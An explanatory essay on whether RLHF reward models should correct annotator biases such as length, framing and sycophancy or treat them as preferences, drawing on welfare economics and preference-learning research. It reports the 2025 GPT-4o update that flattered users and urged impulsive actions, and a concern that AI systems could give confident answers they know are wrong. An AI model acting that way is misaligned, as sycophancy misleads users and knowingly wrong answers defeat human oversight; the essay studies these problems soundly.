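# Should reward models correct for known biases in human judgment, or treat them as preferences?

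## How human choices become a reward, and where bias enters

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's answers, giving higher scores to answers people are more likely to choose. Companies pay or invite people, called annotators, to judge AI answers. Developers train the reward model on these judgments, then use its scores to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

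Annotators respond to more than the merits of what they read. They pick longer answers more often than shorter ones, and their choices also shift with formatting, the order of the answers, the wording of the question and whatever they saw just before. The term "judgment bias" covers any systematic shift of this kind, whether or not it is an error, and people who build reward models disagree about whether such shifts are errors. If longer answers win because hurried annotators mistake length for quality, a reward model that scores length highly reproduces that mistake, and its makers have reason to correct it. If people simply like fuller answers, the same reward model is working as intended.

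### From a comparison to a trained model

In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes the standard process. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better one. The stored choices are the preference data. Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing. For example, plenty of people can tell which of two poems they prefer without being able to write either.

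Annotation interfaces vary, and Lambert shows several in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the course textbook. In an early tool at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, annotators talked with the model and then chose between two candidate replies on an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two replies side by side during ordinary use, and Arena, a public site for comparing models, adds a button for ties. Much of this detail is lost before training. Anthropic's researchers reduced the eight points to a binary label, so slight and strong preferences were recorded the same way.

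Companies still collect such choices. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks it gives to crowd workers. AI systems now supply comparisons too, and Lambert notes that the exact balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

The next step turns choices into scores. Suppose each answer has a hidden strength, and A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, we get the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

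P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably an annotator's choices follow differences in reward. At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and as β grows, the annotator gets closer to always picking the higher-reward answer. β is usually left at 1. At that value, two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, a reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

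The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. For each recorded choice, the training program uses the formula to compute the probability of the annotator's choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and the program adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the loss. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and says it is still used because it worked in early RLHF.

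Last comes the policy, which is the chatbot itself, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximize is

expected reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model that training started with. The KL coefficient τ sets how heavily training penalizes that movement, so a smaller τ means stronger optimization. No annotator takes part in this step. Training pushes the policy toward whatever the scores favor, including any bias they contain.

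### What the formula assumes about error

Annotators often disagree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers comparing summaries in one well-known project agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In another, screened annotators comparing chatbot answers agreed at about the same rate. Any model of choice has to account for this disagreement.

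The Bradley-Terry model represents annotators' mistakes as random error. The annotator perceives the worth of each answer with some error and picks whichever looks better. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of each choice is given exactly by the logistic formula. Mistakes are then common when two answers are close in reward and rare when they are far apart, which seems right. But the errors come from the same distribution for every answer, so the model makes no allowance for a tendency to overrate answers that are long, have bullet points or appear on the left of the screen. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) mainly criticize a fixed β for treating every departure from the reward as uniform noise, when some departures are systematic.

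Other versions of the model also assume that annotators' errors favour neither response. An influential 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by supposing that annotators follow the formula 90% of the time and answer completely at random otherwise. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a paper on annotators who fail to notice that someone has swapped their choices, points to a further assumption in how developers use the formula. It describes the pipeline as treating judgments from different annotators, wordings and contexts as interchangeable, so that one annotation per pair is enough.

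A small case shows what happens when the assumption fails. Take two answers to the same prompt and stipulate that they are equally good. One is longer. A thousand annotators compare them, and 600 choose the longer one. Purely random error would have given about 500, with a standard deviation of 16, so luck is not a serious explanation. The formula has only one other place to put the surplus, which is the reward. The loss is smallest where the predicted probability equals the observed share:

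logistic(r(long) − r(short)) = 0.6, so r(long) − r(short) = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

The longer answer therefore gets a reward 0.405 higher. The fitting has worked correctly, since this is the maximum-likelihood estimate. More annotators with the same habits would make the estimate more precise by reducing random error, but they would not remove the bias.

Trusting annotators less makes the implied reward gap larger, so it doesn't solve this problem. With β = 0.5, the same 60% implies a gap of 0.811, because when annotators are noisier, it takes a larger difference in reward to produce the same split. With β back at 1 and Christiano's 10% of random answers added, the gap is 0.452. (Halving β doubles every other gap in the data too, so the relative weight of length doesn't change.) Developers also can't determine the right β from the choices alone. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating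 it requires calibration against a known reward function, and most tasks don't have one.

In practice, a reward model fits many thousands of pairs with a single set of parameters. If people choose the longer answer slightly more often than they should, the easiest way to lower the loss is to add a general bonus for length. Training then pushes the policy to write longer answers on every prompt, and strong optimization can make it favor length far more than a 60:40 split would.

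### Framing, anchoring, order and length

A framing effect is a change in judgment when the same content is described in different words. For example, people judge a treatment with a "90% survival rate" differently from one with a "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest comparing two wordings of an annotation question, "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?" Both are meant to measure the same thing, but "dangerous" may bring other associations to mind. Framing effects are hard to detect in finished data because a project normally uses one wording throughout, which influences every label and leaves no other wording to compare. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, call it a strong assumption that the interface either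 doesn't matter or already brings out stable preferences.

Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen value, label or example on a later judgment. An annotator who sees the system's predicted rating next to an answer, or a colleague's earlier label, tends to give a similar one. Kaufmann and colleagues warn of this when annotators can see predictions based on other people's feedback. An annotator can also anchor on the previous item, so a mediocre answer looks fine after three terrible ones.

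An order effect is a change in judgment caused by sequence. It can favour what came first (primacy) or what came last (recency). When annotators compare answers, the usual worry is that they choose the one in first position more often than they should. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a paper on how preferences differ between text and speech, lists this among the known biases of preference data. The order of the tasks also matters, because annotators learn the job and then tire of it.

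The length effect is annotators' tendency to choose longer answers more often, whatever the reason. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert shows a ranking screen where "Paris." loses to "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." The second answer is longer, but it also contains more information, some of which the annotator may have enjoyed, and a date the annotator probably didn't check. *Same Words, Different Judgments* defines length bias more strictly, as longer responses winning "regardless of content", so counting how often longer answers win isn't enough to establish it.

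These effects influence the reward in different ways. A reward model scores an answer given its prompt, without information about the answer's position on the screen. Suppose two answers are equally good, but whichever comes first wins 60% of the time. If the software shuffles the positions, each answer comes first in half the comparisons and wins 60% of those and 40% of the others, which makes 50% overall and a fitted gap of zero. The position effect becomes noise, which blurs the gaps between answers that really differ but gives no answer a bonus. Anchoring on the previous item behaves similarly if the queue is random. Shuffling doesn't remove the effects of length, formatting or sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. These are properties of the text, so the reward model can learn to score them.

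*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a plausible and testable hypothesis, that working conditions can shift an annotator's state for a sustained period, so that the label reflects that state instead of a stable judgment of the answers. If this is true, the distortion would be hard to detect in a dataset that contains only prompts, answers and choices.

### A mistake to remove or a taste to serve

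The 0.405 could have quite different causes. Perhaps the annotators were short of time and assumed the longer answer had taken more work; if shown what they had done, they would call the two answers equal. Or perhaps six in ten of them like a fuller explanation and would say so again tomorrow. Either way, the longer answer gets 600 choices out of 1,000, and the reward is the same. The formula has a single quantity, r, for everything that moves choices in a consistent direction. As Lambert points out, that one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and any effect of how the comparison was framed.

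The stipulation that the two answers were "equally good" also assumed a standard of quality separate from what people choose. Someone who rejects that assumption will reply that the answers weren't equally good for these annotators, since most of them preferred one, and that 0.405 fairly measures how much better it was. Ghafouri and colleagues, who criticize current practice, concede part of this. They write that if an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, that can count as a weak preference, and training on it can be defensible. They object when the variation follows features that a model should not learn, such as surface wording or presentation order, or when the annotator had no preference. But the dispute is about which features a model should not learn, and collecting more choices of the same kind would not settle it.

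Researchers have proposed three ways to respond to bias in human choices. The first is to correct for it. Horter and colleagues assume that people hold true preferences which a bias can obscure, so they give less weight to comparisons that look biased, which brings the reward closer to what annotators would have chosen without the bias. The second is to take the choices as given, on the view that they are the best available evidence of what people want, and that developers who override them substitute their own taste. The third is to improve how developers collect the choices, by rewording the question, redesigning the screen, training annotators or testing whether they answer consistently, so that fewer doubtful choices enter the data.

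## The case for correcting: people make choices they would not stand by

An annotator who compares two answers is usually trying to pick the accurate one or the one that will help the person who asked, and can choose the wrong one. People who favour correction want the reward model to learn what annotators would choose with enough attention and information. They treat the recorded choice as evidence of that, often good but fallible.

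Supporters of correction argue that annotators can unknowingly make choices that don't serve their own aims. Hurried or tired annotators tend to make similar mistakes, so the mistakes don't cancel out, and the reward model treats what they mistakenly favored as quality. Training then builds those mistakes into a chatbot that a great many people use. If the annotators would take those choices back, there is little reason to preserve them. Horter and colleagues add that people use mental shortcuts to save time, though they lose some accuracy. A language model doesn't have the same limits of time and effort, so it has little to gain from copying the shortcuts.

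The argument for correcting depends mostly on the claim that annotators would take back their biased choices. That is close to certain in some cases but a guess in others.

### From clear errors to contested ones

Horter and colleagues begin with the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. People read about Linda, an outspoken and bright 31-year-old woman who studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They are then asked whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second description, but it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5% of women like Linda are bank tellers and 90% of those are feminists, the second description fits only 4.5% of women like her. Psychologists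 call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot the question, and annotators compare a correct answer with a fallacious one. If three in four choose the fallacious answer, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward that is ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than the correct answer's. We can object to this without a theory of human welfare, because the annotators were trying to say which description was more probable and got it wrong.

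A confident false answer is nearly as clear a case. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. One answer states the wrong year with confidence, and the other gives the right year but suggests checking it. An annotator who doesn't look it up may well prefer the first because it sounds surer. If the annotator then learned the right year, the preference should reverse, since they wanted the correct year. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, ranks five outcomes in a way that fits this judgment, with a hedged right answer second and a confident wrong answer last.

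Length is a harder case. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, offer several explanations for reward models that favour long answers. Annotators may be rewarding informative answers, which tend to be long, while the reward model learns to score the length. In that case the annotators made no mistake, but the reward model learned the wrong thing from them. Annotators may also be too tired to judge the content, or find it too difficult, and so assume that longer is better. They probably wouldn't stand by such a choice after a rest and a second look. But Shah and colleagues also allow that annotators might have a baseline "preference or bias" for longer answers, without saying which, even when the extra words add nothing. If so, it isn't obvious what there is to correct.

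Tone raises a similar difficulty. People tend to judge things by their own beliefs and outlook, which psychologists call egocentric bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that this might lead annotators to endorse answers that agree with them, and so train reward models to reward sycophancy. People would likely regret preferring a flattering answer that led them into a bad decision, but they might not regret liking a warm reply to a sad message, where the warmth was arguably part of the help.

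OpenAI ran into this problem when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI acknowledged that its changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article, reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but the company launched it because trials with users had gone well. OpenAI concluded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term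 satisfaction.

This is a good real example in favour of correcting, because users' quick ratings favoured a model that the company withdrew within days. But it doesn't quite show that users regretted their ratings, since those who pressed thumbs-up may not be the ones who complained.

### The standard from welfare economics

Economists faced this problem in people's decisions about saving, eating and shopping long before reward models existed. If people sometimes choose badly by their own standards, their choices are an imperfect guide to what is good for them. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose steering people toward options that make them better off "as judged by themselves", so the standard is meant to come from the chooser and not the planner. But Thaler and Sunstein mean the judgment a person would reach with full attention, complete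 information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. No annotator has ever met those conditions, so a developer can only estimate what one would choose under them.

Thaler and Sunstein also argue that some steering is unavoidable. The manager of a cafeteria has to put some dish first in the line, and that dish will sell better. A developer is in a similar position, because leaving the preference data alone and fixing β at 1 assumes that annotators' mistakes favour no particular kind of answer. Advocates of correction can fairly say that they are replacing this assumption with one that has some support from psychology.

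The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel gave a more exact procedure in 2009. They describe each choice by the options on offer and the "ancillary conditions", which are features such as order, wording or a time limit that affect behaviour but not what the options are worth. Option x counts as better than option y for a person if that person never picks y when x is available, whatever the conditions. If the person's choice between them changes with the conditions, neither option counts as better. The analyst may then set aside choices where separate evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options, and apply the same test to the rest. Bernheim and Rangel use the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Stepping in front of a car is not evidence that these visitors wanted to be hit, because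 they did not realise it was coming.

Here is how that might work for length. Suppose an annotator picks the longer of two answers when given twenty seconds and the shorter one when given five minutes. Together, those choices don't settle which answer is better. If eye-tracking shows that people with twenty seconds read only the opening lines, this approach discards the hurried choice because of the haste, not the length, and ranks the shorter answer higher. If the annotator picks the longer answer both times, it ranks higher with or without the hurried choice, and a developer who marked it down for its length would be making a mistake.

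Defenders of correction can use this procedure without assuming that people have a fully formed true preference behind their behaviour, an assumption that the economist Robert Sugden rejects. But a reward model assigns a number to every answer, so a developer who adopts the procedure still has to decide what to do with all the pairs of answers that get no verdict.

### Who holds the view in AI

Horter and colleagues take the stronger position, since they assume that true preferences lie behind biased choices. In support, they cite their earlier study, which found that in some circumstances people preferred a machine to follow an instruction's intent rather than its literal wording.

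Shah and colleagues are more tentative. They note that RLHF trains a system to produce answers that raters endorse, while psychologists have found that people make decisions they would not endorse "upon deeper reflection". They name two remedies, which are to avoid situations in which the bias is extreme or to correct for it by "inverting" a model of human behaviour. Inverting the model means inferring the reward from the observed choices after allowing for the bias. Suppose experiments had shown that haste alone produces the 60:40 split between equally good answers described earlier, and that it adds a constant 0.405 to the longer answer's advantage in the formula. If 70% of hurried annotators then choose a longer answer, the usual fit gives it an advantage of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. Subtracting 0.405 leaves 0.442, so the longer answer still comes out ahead, but by about half as much.

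The subtraction is only as accurate as the 0.405, and someone has to estimate that number for each bias. Shah and colleagues call it "ambitious" to learn a model of the relevant biases from data, and plan to focus their own research on having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. They write that new biases may become relevant as AI improves and its answers become harder to rate. They also worry about AI systems giving confident answers that withstand human scrutiny even though the system knows they are wrong. A reward model that has learned to favour confidence would offer little protection against such answers.

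Two leading developers have published policies that distinguish what pleases people now from what they would want on reflection. One is Anthropic, which uses its constitution to train Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. The document warns that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment. It says that acceptable reliance on Claude is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, Claude can simply supply code to someone who doesn't want to learn how to write it.

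OpenAI takes a similar line. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, it tells its models to act as a "firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise, and to push back politely when a request runs against the user's best interests. It also says that the factual content of an answer should not change with the way the user phrases an objective question, which amounts to a ban on one kind of framing effect. (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries of changes don't mention the passages on sycophancy.)

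Both companies set limits on this. Askell and colleagues say that Claude should not make too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. OpenAI likewise tells its models to respect the user's final decision and individual tastes (its example is anchovy ice cream).

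So the developers accept the correcting view's premise that momentary approval is the wrong target, but this doesn't commit them to its remedy. These passages are about how a chatbot should treat its user, and a company can act on them with written rules and extra training, without reweighting any comparisons. A chatbot that suspects a mistake can also ask the user about it, while a developer who adjusts stored choices months later usually can't ask the annotators.

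### The charge of paternalism

Horter and colleagues ask what it means to recover a true preference that differs from the one a person expressed, and they concede that letting a language model overrule explicit human feedback risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They also note that users of the finished model may accept its answers with little questioning. An annotator's mistake can therefore mislead users if the model learns it.

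Supporters of correction could also argue that the charge of paternalism fits annotators poorly, because paternalism usually means overriding people's choices for their own good, and annotators are mostly judging on behalf of strangers. Correcting an annotator's error about probability is more like checking a witness's statement than running someone's life. The charge has more force when users rate their own conversations, as they did with GPT-4o.

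The reply of Horter and colleagues certainly covers the material they tested, but it may not extend beyond it. They used one set of 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases and another of about 29,000 covering 29. They turned each question into a pair of answers, one that was correct, or at least the least biased on offer, and one that showed the bias. When a question has a right answer, correcting the choice overrides nobody's taste. The researchers also simulated the annotations by marking the biased answer as preferred in a set share of the pairs. That is a reasonable way to test a training method, but it left no annotator to ask whether the correction was welcome.

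The reply is much weaker for length and warmth, where there is no answer key. Psychological experiments aren't enough to replace one, because many of them show only that people depart from some model of rational choice, and people sometimes stand by those choices. Shah and colleagues include risk aversion in their list of biases that might affect annotators, but economists ordinarily treat it as a taste. A person who turns down a coin toss that would win or lose them $1,000 can hear the odds explained, agree that the bet is fair, and turn it down again. If that person prefers cautious financial advice, it's hard to see what error a developer would be correcting.

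Horter and colleagues base the weight on the answer the annotator chose, so among people who faced the same question, those who avoided the bias count for more. A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. This is right for the Linda problem, where the minority is correct. But if people were comparing two drafts of a condolence letter, a language model's opinion about tone could overrule most of them.

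## The case for taking choices as given

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose the longer of two answers. We know what they chose, but the claim that some of them really wanted the shorter one is a theory. People who take choices as given would train the reward model on the recorded choices without correcting them, because they trust those choices more than the theory.

The arguments for this view come from economics and machine learning. Economists writing about shoppers and savers objected to the idea of hidden "true" preferences and to experts who claim to know them. Machine-learning researchers showed mathematically how orderly preferences can produce odd-looking data, and made the practical argument that errors average out.

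### No hidden chooser to consult

Correcting a choice requires a standard to correct it toward. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticizes the usual approach in economics, "preference purification", which treats a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and works out what the person would have chosen without them. This approach pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. Psychologists can explain the shell, including its lapses of attention and self-control, but economists assume that the agent inside arrives at consistent preferences without explaining how it does so.

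One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students were given the mug first and asked what price they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. The gap looks irrational because both groups could leave with the same things, but it doesn't follow that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

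Better reasoning may not reveal a fixed preference behind a biased choice. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact in memory. SuperReasoner knows how cake affects his health and how much he would enjoy it. If those facts don't settle which matters more to him, he still feels Joe's pull toward the more prominent dish, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. If we insisted that a rational person must have a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and it's hard to see why that ranking would count as Joe's.

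An annotator might prefer the fuller of two travel itineraries in the morning and the shorter one after hours of reading. The annotator may have no truer preference behind these two choices, although Horter and colleagues assume that one exists.

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, thinks this critique proves less than it seems to. Thoma agrees that people don't have consistent underlying preferences. But an economist can start from a person's current aims and correct only faulty reasoning about how to achieve them, and Thoma argues that Bernheim and Rangel's procedure can be defended on that basis. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, answers that people's sense of what matters to them may shift with momentary cues too.

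If Sugden is right, his argument also weakens the case for taking choices as given. An annotator's click depends on context, such as the screen and the time of day, so it is no more their true preference than the click they would have made on another screen. The argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who says they have found the true preference, but it gives little reason to treat the raw click as that preference.

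Infante and colleagues would accept simplifying inconsistent preferences to fit a model, which they call "regularisation". Similarly, an economist who models unemployment has to give every job seeker one home address, though some have two and some have none, and nobody thinks this uncovers a hidden truth. A reward model needs one number per answer, so developers can't avoid some regularisation. On this view, they may reduce the bonus for length, but they have to defend that as a modelling decision, not as a discovery about annotators.

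In *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden (2018) proposes a more radical alternative. As Mitrouchev explains in *Normative Economics Without the Concept of Preference*, Sugden asks how much people can choose from instead of whether they get what they prefer. On this view, a larger set of options serves a person better than a smaller one, whatever they turn out to want. Someone choosing a pension at thirty can prefer the bigger one without knowing what they will spend it on at eighty. Mitrouchev objects that some people find too many options overwhelming and others want to bind themselves. Jane, for example, would like to have only fruit available later, but Sugden's standard always ranks a choice between fruit and cake higher.

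This standard ranks sets of options, but a reward model has to rank the options themselves, so the standard can't determine what reward a longer answer should get. It does imply that letting users set the length they want is better than having a developer decide for everyone. That is an alternative to correction, but it changes the product rather than the preference data.

### Whose judgment replaces the annotator's

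Anyone who corrects people's choices without being able to observe their true preferences needs another standard. Economists often use expected utility theory, which says that a rational person weights each outcome by its probability. Real people, however, care more about going from a 99% chance of a large prize to certainty than about going from 10% to 11%. Some economists treat this departure from the theory as an error and remove it from the data. But as Infante and colleagues point out, the people in experiments on this effect know the probabilities, because the experimenter has told them. The correction therefore doesn't fix a false belief.

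Sugden discusses an experiment that more closely resembles annotation. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi asked people to value the same investment under two descriptions, one giving the final payout and the other the rate of return. Someone who fully understands compound interest would give the same value both times. When people who misunderstood it gave different values, the researchers treated the value based on the payout as correct. Sugden replies that investment firms commonly use both descriptions and that neither is more correct. The inconsistency was real, but the researchers also chose which value to trust, which Sugden calls "rationalistic elitism".

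If annotators favour the long answer in one layout and the short one in another, a developer has to decide which layout brings out the bias. When Horter and colleagues have a language model flag biased answers, the flags depend on that model's training and instructions. One team's standards may then replace the varied tastes of thousands of annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues don't want developers to take choices as given, but they also see this as "a political question about whose judgments get to count as human values".

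I don't think this amounts to a ban on correcting, though, because the annotators' choices were never free of the developer's judgment.

 

Lambert notes that annotators work from detailed written instructions, and that the set OpenAI published in 2022 included pages of guidance on ranking helpful, truthful and harmless answers. Whether annotators have any special authority is a separate question, but the argument does show that a developer who corrects for bias should say openly what standard the correction applies, and why.

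### Disagreement that looks like irrationality

A reward model's inputs don't include who was choosing, what that person knew or how tired they were. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls all such missing information "hidden context". It proves that if a developer fits the Bradley-Terry model to unlimited comparisons of evenly sampled pairs, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives, regardless of how much anyone cares about the outcome.

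Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it is worth an average of 1.2 units per user (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But the answer without the grant wins 80% of comparisons, so its reward is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. Training then pushes the chatbot to drop the information, even though no user chose irrationally.

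With three answers, the fitted reward can rank one answer above another that most annotators prefer. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40, but A wins only 60% of its comparisons with C, while B wins all of its comparisons with C. B's average win rate is therefore 70% and A's is 60%, so B gets the higher reward. If nobody had written C, A would have gotten the higher reward. Taking the choices as given therefore doesn't determine the reward, which also depends on the voting rule implicit in the formula and on which answers were available.

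This result helps defenders of recorded choices because it shows that a strange pattern in pooled data does not prove that anyone made a mistake. A developer who smooths the pattern away may be erasing the preferences of a group of people. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also count irrationality as hidden context, so tiredness and family income enter their equations in the same way, and the mathematics does not justify presuming that a pattern is a preference. They also prove that no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone in every case.

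They propose giving each answer a range of scores, so that the disagreement stays visible. They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with no labels to show the reward model which were which. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one on 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. When answers were ranked by the low end of each range, one version of their model did so on 13%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. They overruled no annotator, but they did choose to give the worst scores the most weight.

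### Three answers in a circle

Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A is a textbook case of irrational choice. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show that three perfectly consistent people can produce it between them. With names added, their example looks like this:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | C | A | B |
| Ben | B | C | A |
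| Cleo | A | B | C |

Ana and Cleo prefer answer A to answer B. Ben and Cleo prefer B to answer C, and Ana and Ben prefer C to A. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this cycle. A two-thirds share requires a reward gap of ln 2, or 0.693. A would have to be 0.693 above B, and B 0.693 above C, which puts A 1.386 above C. But C also has to be 0.693 above A. The best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair instead of the two-to-one majorities.

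Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. They then look for a policy that no rival policy can beat more than half the time, called a Nash equilibrium. Always answering A doesn't meet this standard, because a rival that always answers C wins two-thirds of the comparisons, but giving each answer a third of the time does. Against a rival that always answers A, this mixture wins half the comparisons when it produces A, a third when it produces B and two-thirds when it produces C, which averages one half. The same holds against B and C. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states more generally that such a mixture exists even when a cycle rules out a single best answer.

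Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent cycles with less computation. They give each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score, so they don't have to run a model on every possible pair. With two numbers per answer, each answer can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a circle. The log-odds that one answer beats another are the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each with length 0.895, the log-odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A are each 0.693, as the example requires. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the second number is the same for every answer. On a set of cyclic preferences they assembled, their model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing.

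*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the Nash approach to diffusion models, which are used to generate images. Nash methods take human choices more literally than an ordinary reward model does. But a model flexible enough to fit a cycle will also fit a 60:40 tendency to choose padded answers, so its flexibility doesn't help distinguish the two. It's unclear how often real annotators' choices form cycles. Zhang and colleagues' test shows what their model can represent, and Munos and colleagues describe intransitivity in individual people as a long-standing research question.

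### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A more practical defence is that existing pipelines work well enough. Ghafouri and colleagues describe, in order to dispute it, the view that annotators are sometimes inconsistent but that the inconsistencies are minor and average out at scale. A theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues supports this view under certain assumptions. If errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and a mild technical condition holds, the fitted rewards rank answers by their average utility.

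Averaging doesn't remove errors that push annotators in the same direction. Suppose an annotator's impression of a long answer is the sum of its real merit, a bias toward length that all annotators share, and a personal quirk. Adding more annotators shrinks the average quirk toward zero but leaves the shared bias the same size, so it couldn't remove the bias from the 60:40 split. The theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it averages utility as annotators perceive it, which already includes the shared bias.

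Errors that average out to zero can still do harm if they are more common for some answers than for others. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, answers are worth anything from 0 to 1. Annotators perceive values below 0.8 correctly, but they perceive higher values as either double the true value or zero, with equal chances, so their perception is right on average. Yet an answer worth 0.9 has a Borda count (its average chance of winning a comparison) of only 0.50, the same as an answer worth 0.4, while an answer worth 0.79 gets 0.89. The reward model therefore penalizes answers that people find hard to judge.

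Ghafouri and colleagues offer evidence that inconsistent annotators' ratings lean in one direction. In a dataset called PluriHarms, people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the rating gap could come from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Lenient annotators also aren't necessarily wrong, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model. Still, filtering would not have changed so many verdicts if the inconsistent annotators' errors had simply cancelled out.

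### An annotator who prefers a falsehood

This view is hardest to defend when an annotator picks a confident answer that gives the wrong year for the bridge. The annotator wants the right year and doesn't know that they have just rejected it. A developer who takes the choice as given trains the chatbot to make the kind of error the annotator was trying to prevent.

The economists concede that some choices are mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy the same energy at a higher price have made one, because the ranking by price doesn't depend on anyone's perceptions. Sugden considers Norma, who picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. It contains pears, and if she had looked inside she would have taken the red box, which contains apples. Sugden grants that correcting for this sort of error "may be unexceptionable". There is also less reason to worry about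 imposing an outsider's standard when correcting an annotator's error of this kind, since the annotator's own aim supplies the standard. The statistical arguments don't justify leaving such errors uncorrected either. If most annotators don't know the date, the wrong year has the higher Borda count, and recruiting more of them only confirms that result.

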